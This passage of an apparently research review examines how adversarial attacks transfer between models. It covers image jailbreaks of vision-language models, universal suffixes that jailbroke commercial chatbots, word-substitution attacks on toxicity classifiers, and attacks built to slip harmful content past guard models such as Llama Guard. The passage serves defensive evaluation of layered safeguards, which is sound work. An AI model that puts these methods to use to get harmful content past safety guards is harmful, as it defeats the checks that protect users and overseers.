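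Yao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the transfer error. If the surrogates' complexity and dependence on each other stay fixed, the bound falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of surrogates. It is also tighter when the surrogates are simpler and less dependent on each other. This suggests that attackers should use more surrogates, make them more varied, and use simpler ones if the attack overfits.

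To test the theory, the team trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets of small images, combining six designs, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of a penalty that keeps weights small. They built attacks on up to 18 of these surrogates at a time and tested the attacks on a ResNet-18, a larger network of a different design. Success rose steadily as they added surrogates, but diversity contributed little. The diversity term was 10 to 100 times smaller than the vulnerability term, and on one dataset it sometimes fell while success rose.

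The main theorem assumes that the surrogates and the held-out model come from the same population of models, although the team sketches an extension to different populations. A company's closed guard may well come from a different population than the guards an attacker can download, since the company may have trained it on private data. Adding more public surrogates would then help the attacker against the closed guard only to the extent that it resembles the public ones.

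### Choosing surrogates cheaply

Computing gradients for dozens of surrogate models at every step takes a lot of time and memory, and most attacks have used fewer than five. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept a pool of 20 convolutional networks and drew four at random for each of the attack's ten steps. With a standard untargeted attack, the average success rate on eight held-out models was 88.4%, compared with 72.6% for four fixed surrogates. Using all 20 at every step raised it to 93.2% but took five times as much time and memory. Random sampling therefore gave about three quarters of the larger pool's improvement over four fixed surrogates, with no extra computation per step.

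The attacks also worked on vision transformers, although the pool contained none. On ViT-base, success rose from 54.7% with four fixed surrogates to 77.3% with random draws and 85.5% with all 20.

Another approach is to improve how a few surrogates are combined. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) give more weight to surrogates whose gradients also fool the others, and ignore parts of the image where the gradients disagree too much. On small images, this beat an earlier method by more than 15 points on average. But when Yang and colleagues ran the same technique on ImageNet with four surrogates, it reached 73.8%, barely above plain averaging, while adding more surrogates helped much more.

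The choice of models also matters. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes searching a pool of image encoders, the parts of multimodal models that process pictures, discarding those whose attacks transferred poorly and keeping a mixture that cut pictures into patches of different sizes. Four well-chosen encoders brought clear gains even with plain averaging. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends starting with the two models whose gradients are least alike and repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. This fits the theoretical case for variety but also risks gradient conflict, so an attacker would probably need to combine it with a method that looks for directions the models share.

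### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

The evidence so far suggests that joint optimization is a serious threat to premise 2. The most striking evidence to the contrary comes from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024). A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Those in the study had an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The researchers built image jailbreaks, which are pictures that make a model comply with harmful requests sent along with them, and attacked and tested more than 40 open models in all.

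The attacks always worked on their surrogates, even for harmful requests not used to build them, but had almost no effect on other models. This held even when the surrogate and the held-out model shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. For each of three different groups of eight models, the team then optimized one image against all eight jointly. Each image jailbroke all eight of its surrogates and no model outside the group. Optimizing against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing against one.

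Attacks did transfer between nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models that started from identical weights and differed only in extra training data. They attacked the one with the least extra data and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were. The score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three models, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacks also transferred to later versions of the same model, but weakened as training continued. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

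Larger groups of surrogates helped in this setting. With eight close relatives of the held-out model as surrogates, the score came near its maximum. However, attacks optimized against eight close relatives did not transfer to one model that had started from the same weights but whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. An image of the size they used can take roughly 10^2,000,000 forms, while a short string of attack text can take only about 10^100. Eight surrogates are then far too few to rule out solutions that work only on those eight. This would explain why fooling eight was as easy as fooling one, but it can't be the full explanation, because attacks transferred in the scaling experiments on classifiers even though each photograph had about 10^185,000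 permitted alterations.

### Misreading a picture and obeying a request

The CLIP attacks on GPT-4o and the failed jailbreaks both used altered pictures against models that answer in text. The CLIP attacks were meant to make the model describe a cat that wasn't there, while the jailbreaks were meant to make it give help it would otherwise refuse.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation of that input. Suppose a network computes φ(x), a list of H numbers representing the input x, and then outputs w·φ(x). A second network represents the same input as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation, and uses the weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

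If the attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation, the first network's output shifts by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is random, the second shift is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)) times that of the first. When H is 4,096, a common representation size for language models, the ratio is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a language model with a connector attached takes text as its input, while a picture acts more like a change to its internal representation. Each model's connector produces a different kind of representation, so a jailbreak that depends on the details of one won't work on other models. They found that no two of the models they compared represented pictures similarly just after the connector. Attacks did transfer when they bypassed the connector and optimized a change to what the language model receives.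 Text jailbreaks built using two vision-language models also worked on some of 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

The theory assumes that networks differ only by a rotation, but real networks differ in other ways too. It also doesn't explain why an earlier team found no transfer of image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which have no separate connector. Gupta and colleagues can only suggest that those models also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer.

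They also don't discuss why an image can make so many vision-language models detect the same false object. One plausible explanation is that different encoders learn to identify the same content in an image, and every connector must pass that content on for the model to work. A false object could then pass through any connector, but a jailbreak that relies on one connector's quirks could not. If so, misreadings should transfer less well between encoders trained in different ways, and *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* has preliminary evidence of this. Its attack succeeded on 82% of attempts against a CLIP encoder but on 39% to 52% against three others.

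Later work showed that the difficulty of transferring image jailbreaks was partly due to the attack method. Using a single surrogate model, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, reached an average success rate of 52% on five held-out open models, compared with 6% without an attack. On three commercial models, the average was 32%, compared with 20% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues had reported only that they failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, not that none existed. The commercial result is still modest, and far below the rates at which similar models misread pictures.

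A guard that checks pictures is more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the language model behind it appears to be. An attacker only has to make the guard misread a harmful picture as harmless, and attacks that cause misreading have transferred very well. Getting the language model to comply is a separate and apparently harder task for an image attack. Developers who make a guard by lightly retraining a public model face a further risk, because an attacker could retrain the same model several times in different ways and use the results as surrogates. In the experiments with close relatives, even the image jailbreaks of 2024 succeeded against groups of models related in this way.

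## Transfer of text attacks between language models and between guard models

Experiments on image classifiers gave premise 2 little support. Text attacks are more relevant because most guard models read text, which an attacker can alter in fewer ways than a photograph. Researchers have tested whether text attacks transfer between classifiers, between language models and, in a few experiments, to guard models.

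### What changes from pixels to words

A language model's tokens come from a fixed list, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't, for example, use a word halfway between "dull" and "soporific". The gradient still shows which direction would help the attack, but there may be no token in that direction.

Optimizing one attack against several models at once is also harder with text than with images, because language models split text into tokens differently. The image classifiers all took the same pixels, so attackers could average their gradients. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, could not optimize one attack against Llama 2 and Gemma together because the two model families use different token vocabularies.

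Unlike a small change to an image, changing a single word can change the correct label of a text. Researchers therefore often restrict attacks on text classifiers to synonyms, though this only partly solves the problem. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, print a news item in which "President Bush" has become "Chairman Bush". All 63 classifiers in the study misclassified the item, although a reader would still know what it was about despite the odd wording.

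A jailbreak of a guarded model must get past the guard and still draw a harmful answer from the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, encountered this with Claude's chat interface, which seemed to have a filter that blocked many prompts before the model answered. They doubted that the filter would help for long, because similar detectors for altered images had all failed once attackers targeted the detector and the classifier together.

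Text jailbreaks fall roughly into two kinds. A token-level attack adds a string that looks like noise and leaves the request readable. A meaning-level attack rewords the request or puts it in another setting, such as a story or a role-play. One might expect meaning-level attacks to transfer better, because any capable model can follow a story, while a noise string works because a particular model happens to react to it.

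### Attacks on text classifiers

Yuan and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments on text classifiers. Their 63 classifiers sorted film reviews or news items and differed in design, depth, how they represented words, and whether they took words, parts of words or single characters as input. The team attacked 1,000 texts per dataset by replacing words with synonyms, then picked 500 attacks that had fooled the source classifier and tried them on the others.

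The table gives average transfer rates, in percent, for news items under one of the two attack methods. An LSTM reads text in sequence, a CNN is a convolutional network, and the BERT family are transformers pretrained on huge amounts of text.

| Attack built on | LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

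About a third of the attacks transferred from one architecture to another, except when the held-out classifier belonged to the BERT family. As with images, transfer rates depend on direction. Attacks built on a BERT model get past an LSTM almost twice as often as attacks built on an LSTM get past a BERT model.

To find out which property matters most, the team compared transfer to each held-out classifier with a baseline, since some classifiers are easier to fool than others. The baseline was how well attacks transferred between two copies of the classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. On news items, transfer fell 29 percentage points below the baseline when the surrogate split text differently, 20 points when it had a different design, 9 when it used different word representations and 7 when it had a different depth.

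These figures, which show a large effect from using different tokenizers, come from a greedy attack that changes one word after another. With the second method, a genetic search that keeps recombining its best attempts, the four properties came out in the same order, but the gaps shrank to between 1 and 5 points on both datasets, so different tokenizers hardly mattered. The greedy-attack figures alone therefore don't show that two guards with different tokenizers would protect each other.

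Yuan and colleagues also attacked small groups of classifiers jointly. These attacks transferred better than attacks on a single classifier, though adding classifiers beyond about six helped less. They then used the results from a group of six to make a fixed list of word replacements, which an attacker can apply without querying the target. The list fooled the 63 classifiers on 69% of news items on average. The greedy attack, run directly against each classifier with about 176 queries per text, had about the same success rate (69.1%), while the genetic search reached 82%. The BERT family was again the most robust, misclassifying 33% of news items and 58% of film reviews.

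The six surrogates were among the 63 classifiers, so that test was not entirely held-out. The team repeated the procedure on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and tried the new list on three classifiers that had not been used to create it. The new list succeeded on 68% to 74% of the texts.

The replacements often exploit accidental correlations in the training data. In the film reviews, "web" was associated with praise and "network" with criticism, so replacing "web" with "network" lowered a review's score. Any classifier trained on those reviews could learn the same association.

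Results from other experiments vary widely. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) concluded that text attacks lose much of their strength on another model. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), phrases built on an LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14% to 51%. The attack in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) still succeeded more than 80% of the time when the researchers exchanged its texts between BERT and a CNN. As with images, a low transfer rate from one method does not mean that two classifiers have different weaknesses.

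### The dispute over universal suffixes

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that adding one noise-like string to the end of a request could jailbreak several companies' models. They found such suffixes by automated search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on 388 harmful requests not used in the search. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
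|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The success rate of nearly 87% for GPT-3.5 includes every request for which at least one of four suffixes worked. A single suffix worked about half the time. The team suggested that GPT-3.5 may have been an easy target because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna is therefore a rough copy of GPT-3.5, like the substitute models of 2016 that imitated image classifiers. Claude 2, a closed model unrelated to Vicuna, is a fairer test, and the attacks succeeded on it about 2% of the time.

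Meade and colleagues (2024) repeated the search, tried the suffixes on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful answers. The results depended largely on how developers had trained the model. The average increase was close to zero on the six models that had gone through preference tuning, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had learned only by imitating example answers, and the suffixes worked on some of them (MPT, Koala and the smaller Guanaco).

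The two studies conflict less than they appear to. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the earlier experiment with the original settings, they got similar success rates on the open models that both studies tested. The suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, but hardly at all on GPT-4. Meade and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the wider range of models they tested.

For a stack of guards, it matters why the suffixes failed on the six preference-tuned models. Suffixes optimized directly on the larger Llama 2 chat model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average. Of three suffixes optimized against both Llama 2 chat models at once, two got no harmful answers from either. Because these models resisted even suffixes optimized on them, the experiment can't show whether their weaknesses differ from Vicuna's. It therefore supports premise 1 of the stacking argument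 (each guard misses little) more than premise 2.

Preference tuning doesn't guarantee such resistance either. The team tuned a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model on preferences, and it was as easy to jailbreak as a version trained only to imitate examples.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Meade and colleagues acknowledged that suffixes that transfer to preference-tuned models might exist. In 2025, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86% on GPT-4o mini and 76% on GPT-4o, using a better method than the one from 2023, which had seemed to transfer unreliably.

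Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) report lower figures in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*. They used the 2023 suffix method on Llama 2 and sent the resulting prompts to three other models. The attack succeeded on 9% of attempts against Llama 2, 7.5% against Phi-2, 15.5% against GPT-3.5 and 17% against GPT-4. These are shares of all attempts, including those that failed on Llama 2, so they are not strictly transfer rates. Some of the successes may also have needed no suffix, since GPT-4 complied with 8% of plain requests in the 2023 experiment, though those requests were different.

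The same study also tested a meaning-level attack, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request while another scores the attempts. Prompts built on Llama 2 succeeded on 3% of attempts against that model and on 7.5% to 9.5% against other models. These rates vary less from model to model than those of the suffixes, but they are not higher. Meade and colleagues had found that an automated attack that produces fluent prompts transferred to preference-tuned models as poorly as the noise strings did. The 2025 study also tested prompts shared on online forums as working jailbreaks, which succeeded on only 1.5% to 7% of attempts.

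These results don't support the expectation that meaning-level attacks transfer better, but the evidence is thin because the models are old and the 2025 comparison depends on an automatic judge that may have been badly wrong.

Slight retraining can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defense against suffix attacks, compared three models with copies that had a small set of extra trained weights. Suffixes built on an original almost never worked on its copy, and those built on the copy almost never worked on the original. Image jailbreaks, by contrast, did transfer between closely related models. But suffixes built on the retrained copies also failed on those copies, so transfer was again low partly because the copies were hard to attack at all. Ordinary retraining might protect a model less.

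Transfer between models is also easy to confuse with transfer between requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested suffixes built for one harmful request to the open model Mistral-7B on other requests. Suffixes built for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests, but on 79% of requests about illegal acts and on every request for misinformation. Suffixes recorded as failures during the search worked more often on other requests (71%) than those recorded as successes (46%). The most likely reason is that adding many kinds of odd text can get Mistral-7B to comply. If so, we can learn little about a suffix from a high success rate on a weakly protected model.

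### How judges distort transfer rates

Someone has to decide whether a language model's answer counts as harmful help. With thousands of answers, researchers leave this to an automatic judge. Suppose an attack truly succeeds in a share t of cases. The judge recognises a share s of the true successes, and wrongly counts a share a of the failures as successes. The reported rate is then

r = s·t + a·(1 − t).

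Suppose a judge correctly counts 95% of successful attacks as successes (s = 95%) but also counts 10% of failed attacks as successes (a = 10%). If an attack truly succeeds 80% of the time on the surrogate, the measured rate is 78%, which is close. If it truly succeeds 2% of the time on a held-out model, the measured rate is 11.7%, nearly six times the true rate. Transfer rates are mostly low, so a lenient judge distorts them far more than the success rate on the surrogate.

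The simplest judge counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Meade and colleagues asked the model Starling how to steal from a shop, with an adversarial suffix attached to the request. Starling agreed to help but then explained how to avoid theft, starting with making a shopping list. The simplest judge would probably have counted this harmless answer as a jailbreak.

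For their main results, Meade and colleagues used the guard model Llama Guard as the judge instead. Its agreement with a human reading of 256 answers was decent, with a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But Llama Guard only assessed whether an answer was harmful, so an abusive reply that ignored the request would also have counted as a successful attack. A guard model is also an awkward choice of judge for attacks aimed at guard models.

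Downey-Webb and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and compared some of its verdicts with those of people. For suffix attacks the two agreed 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. For the meaning-level attack they agreed on 90% of answers from Phi-2, but on only 40% from GPT-4 and 20% from GPT-3.5. (Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests very small samples.)

The 20% agreement between GPT-4 and the human checkers makes the meaning-level result for GPT-3.5 almost impossible to interpret. GPT-4 marked 92.5% of those attempts as failures. If the answers people checked were typical, people must have counted many of these "failures" as successes, and the true success rate is far above 7.5%. If people mostly checked answers that GPT-4 had marked as successes, the true rate is well below 7.5%. The study therefore doesn't show which kind of attack transfers better.

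Separate counts of false positives and false negatives would have helped. Robey's (2024) thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports both rates for six automatic judges, measured against the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. With both rates, a reader can solve the equation above for t.

### From one guard to another

A guard returns "allow" or "block", so researchers can measure transfer between guards without a judge to interpret long answers. They still need a correct label for each input, which depends on whose definition of harm they use.

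Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked two toxicity classifiers, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, by replacing tokens. They then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, a much larger guard model from Meta. An attack transferred if Llama Guard 2 judged the original text correctly but the altered one incorrectly. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful, and Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia users' comments. The table gives transfer rates in percent.

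| Attack built on | Texts | All texts | Toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ToxiGen | 14.6 | 42.2 |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 8.3 | 30.8 |
| BERT | Jigsaw | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 1.8 | 18.9 |

On ToxiGen, between 30% and 40% of the toxic statements that Llama Guard 2 would have caught got past it after an attack that wasn't aimed at it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the transfer negligible, which fits the column for all texts, but that column combines toxic text that passes as harmless with harmless text that the guard flags as toxic. Only the first kind of mistake helps someone trying to get harmful text past a stack of guards.

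Llama Guard 2 missed more toxic statements than the transfer rate suggests, because the rate excludes those it already missed before any attack. It classified only about 69% of the ToxiGen texts correctly without an attack. A guard this inaccurate may also change its verdict after a harmless rewording, so some of the transfers may have little to do with the attack.

The low overall rates on Jigsaw have a different cause. Jigsaw labels rude comments as toxic, but Llama Guard 2 uses a list of hazards that doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. It flagged only about 6.5% of the 583 toxic comments in the attacked collection, which left about 38 that an attack could have made it miss. Most of the other texts were harmless comments that it let through both before and after the attack. The 1.8% and 3.1% therefore mostly reflect different definitions of harm, and the rates for toxic comments rest on a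 few dozen cases. A test that ignores this difference can make two guards look independent when one of them isn't designed to detect the harm being tested.

When the researchers attacked Llama Guard 2 directly on ToxiGen, they succeeded on 80% of 2,000 texts. An attacker with a copy of this guard could easily fool it, which was not true of the preference-tuned language models. The lower transfer rates therefore show that its weaknesses only partly overlap with those of the two smaller classifiers.

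The lowest transfer rates come from guards that check images together with text. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that a guard would flag them as unsafe. They assumed an attacker who wants to make a service useless by having it refuse legitimate users. They built attacks on each of four guards. The attacks succeeded in 75.6% to 85.9% of cases on the guard they were built for, but in only 0.7% to 3.7% on the other three.

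The team attributes this to the guards' different image encoders, since the attack makes a photograph resemble unsafe images as one particular encoder represents them. The altered photographs were not especially fragile, since with smaller alterations the attack on one guard still worked in more than 60% of cases after blurring or compression. But the attack was specific to the guard it targeted, even though two of the four guards come from the same research project.

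This is good evidence for premise 2, but it has two limits. First, Shi and colleagues did not try to make the attack transfer. Their attacker might be a competitor, who would prefer that the images not affect other guards. Second, each attack used a single guard as its surrogate. The images that made GPT-4o report nonexistent cats came from a joint attack on twelve encoders, so an attacker who optimized against several image guards at once might do much better than 3.7%.

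The other limit is that the attacks were meant to cause false alarms, and misses may be easier to cause. An attack that causes a false alarm has to create signs of harm that a particular guard recognises, while one that causes a miss may only need to weaken signs that are already there, which many kinds of change could do. The harmless images also probably started far from the threshold, since the four guards flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered photographs. A harmful image that a guard only just catches would start much closer to it.

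The experiment on toxic text supports this. The transfer rate was 42.2% for toxic ToxiGen texts and 14.6% for toxic and harmless texts combined, so it must have been below 14.6% for harmless texts. The same attack on the same guard made toxic text pass at least about three times as often as it made harmless text look toxic. A developer who used the image guards' 0.7% to 3.7% to predict how often harmful content gets through could greatly underestimate it.

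### What this means for premise 2

Premise 2 is false for word substitutions against text classifiers. In the largest comparison, attacks built on a single surrogate transferred at rates of roughly 17% to 45%, and a list of replacements built on six classifiers worked on most texts without access to the target. The 31% to 42% transfer rates for toxic statements against Llama Guard 2 fit this pattern, even though that guard is much larger than the surrogates and has a different design. A developer who pairs a small toxicity classifier with a large guard should expect a substantial share of the attacks on the classifier to get past the guard too.

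How well token-level jailbreaks transfer between language models depends on the attack. The 2023 method had near-zero transfer to preference-tuned models, but a later attack reached 76% on GPT-4o, so low transfer is not a safe assumption when designing a stack. None of the companies' models in these experiments is current, and today's rates could be higher or lower. There is also no particular reason to expect a suffix that jailbreaks a language model to fool the guard in front of it, and finding one that does both is harder than these figures reflect.

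Premise 2 remains open for meaning-level jailbreaks. The measured rates are low, but the main comparison used an unreliable judge, and the prompts were either old ones from forums or generated by automated methods tuned to a single model.

Altered images that trigger false alarms are the only clear case here of attacks failing to transfer between guards. They fooled one guard at least three quarters of the time and the others almost never. This protects users of a service with several guards from needless refusals. A corresponding test for guards meant to stop harmful images would start with harmful images and build each attack against several guards at once.

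## Why an attack on one model works on another

Transfer rates in the experiments so far run from almost zero to nearly 100%. Understanding why attacks transfer can help a developer predict the rate for a particular pair of guards before combining them. Separately trained models may draw the boundary between two labels in nearly the same place. They may rely on the same faint patterns in their training data. Or the held-out model may be so weak that almost any attack works on it, whichever surrogate the attacker used. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice about which guards to combine.

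### Boundaries in nearly the same place

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own label. The surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary, and an attack changes an input so that it crosses the surrogate's boundary. If the held-out model's boundary is close to the surrogate's, the same change will probably move the input across both.

Yanpei Liu and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of five ImageNet networks on a plane through image space. The plane contained a photograph of an anemone fish, and its axes were VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The five boundaries lay close together, and the networks misclassified the fish after a smaller change along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16's "anemone fish" region also had a small hole, where VGG-16 misclassifies the image but the other four networks do not.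 This may be why very small alterations seldom transferred.

Attacks transfer between these networks even though their gradients are almost at right angles. If the angle were exactly right, a tiny step along VGG-16's gradient wouldn't change another network's loss. But a gradient only describes tiny steps, and the attacks that transferred moved much further. Gradients that are almost at right angles can also be more closely aligned than chance would explain. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. These networks take photographs with about 150,000 pixel values, and in a space that large, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.02 is still close to a right angle, but it is several times larger than that.

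*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distances from inputs to classifiers' decision boundaries, and between the boundaries of different classifiers. It did this across whole test sets, one of handwritten digits and one of Android apps to be classified as harmless or malicious. For most pairs of classifiers, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either of them. With two neural networks, an attack on a digit had to move the input 1.64 units on average to reach the boundary of the surrogate, the network used to create the attack. The other network's boundary was only 0.32 units away from that. The attacks moved inputs 5 units, enough to cross both boundaries. Training the other network to withstand attacks widened the gap to 0.63 units, which was still too small to stop them.

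The team also counted how many separate directions an attacker could use. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with the gradient, so an α of 0.15 allows 44. For two simple networks, the team found an average of 44 directions per picture that fooled the attacked network, of which about 25 also fooled the held-out network. For two convolutional networks, it found 15, of which only about 2 transferred.

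However, boundaries don't have to coincide. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of the digit data on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were accurate and easy to attack directly. Two guards could therefore both be vulnerable, but to different attacks. Whether real guards are like this depends on why boundaries usually coincide, which can't be determined by measuring distances.

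### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the shared boundaries to the training data. They call any function f that assigns a number to an input a feature. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all inputs. In other words, f tends to point to the correct label. The feature is also robust if it still does so after the attacker's worst permitted change δ to each input:

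E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label, including useful but non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse without anyone noticing. A faint texture that usually accompanies cats might be one such feature. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same non-robust features, and reversing those shared features will fool all of them.

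In its main experiment, the team altered pictures slightly so that a trained network mislabelled them, then kept the wrong labels. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". The team trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On a set with ten categories, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. This suggests that the alterations exploited more than meaningless accidents in the first network, since otherwise the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

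In a harder version, all pictures from a category received the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong category. Accuracy was still 43.7% on the first set and 64.4% on the second.

To connect this to transfer, the team altered pictures using a ResNet-50 and trained five other network designs on them. The designs that learned the most were also the ones ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often. This is only a correlation across just five designs, but it is what one would expect if attacks transfer through shared features.

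Some attacks don't fit the theory. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed altered pictures that exploit no such features. These didn't transfer, and a network couldn't learn to classify from them. So the theory may explain transfer well but not every adversarial input. If an attack on one guard fails on another, it may have exploited a quirk of the first, and a better attack could still exploit the features that both guards rely on.

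*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features are entangled with the visible ones, and that attackers can use this connection to make targeted attacks transfer.

Similarly, some text classifiers learned to associate "web" with praise and "network" with criticism. Guards could pick up such cues too. If a safety dataset contains few harmful requests that mention a classroom, every guard trained on it may learn to treat the word as a sign that a request is harmless.

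### When the held-out model is simply weak

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put more weight on the held-out model itself. Suppose the attacker moves an input a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. The held-out model's loss then rises by roughly

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the held-out model's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With direct access, the attacker could have raised the loss by ε · ‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the damage that survives transfer. A gradient of length 8 with a cosine of 0.25 allows as much damage as a gradient of length 2 that aligns perfectly with the surrogate's. A very sensitive model can therefore fall to attacks from surrogates that hardly resemble it.

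The surrogate's complexity also affects transfer. A complex model's loss can rise and fall erratically, and an attack may settle on a peak that exists only in that model. Demontis and colleagues tested classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks on digits, faces and Android malware, and found that attacks made on simpler surrogates usually transferred better.

The formula holds only for small changes to the input. Applied naively to the five ImageNet networks, it would wrongly predict almost no transfer. Even so, a high transfer rate can mean that two models are alike, or just that the held-out model is sensitive and therefore easy to fool.

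### Similar representations in language models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the largest test of whether similar language models share jailbreaks. It defines a prompt's neighbors as the prompts that a model represents in similar ways, and counts two models as similar if prompts have the same neighbors in both.

Take the prompt "How do I boil an egg?" and look only at its two nearest neighbors. In model A these might be "How do I poach an egg?" and "How long does rice take?". In model B they might be "How do I poach an egg?" and "What is in an egg?". The models agree on one neighbor out of three different ones, an overlap of 1/3. Angell and colleagues did this with 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbors of each, and computed

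similarity = (neighbor links found in both models) / (neighbor links found in either).

A score of 0.5 means the models share about 67 of every 100 neighbors, compared with about one by chance. All the prompts are harmless, so the score doesn't depend on how the models react to dangerous requests.

The team tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 adversarial inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, about two million answers. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. An input's strength on a model was the average score of its ten answers, and the input counted as a success if its best answer scored at least 0.5.

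For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, the team then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. The score is the probability that, of two jailbreaks, one that succeeded and one that failed on the second model, the successful one was stronger on the first. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike a transfer rate, the score reflects whether the same jailbreaks work on both models, not how many do.

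No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some inputs may be hard for any model to resist, which would raise measured transfer for every pair but would not by itself make transfer increase with similarity.

### Training on another model's harmless answers

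A third factor, such as how developers train their models, could make models both similar and vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation to make models more similar. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained a "student" on a "teacher's" answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never asked the teacher anything harmful, and they added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data so that it would keep its safeguards.

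In the clearest case, with a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors per 100 to 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher. New attacks optimized on the student after its training also succeeded more on the teacher than those optimized before it.

This is good evidence of cause, because the teacher stayed the same while the surrogate changed. It isn't conclusive, because any extra training might have made the student a better surrogate. One could test this by training the student on a third model's answers and checking whether its attacks still worked better on the original teacher. Similarity also rose sharply at first and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single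 layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

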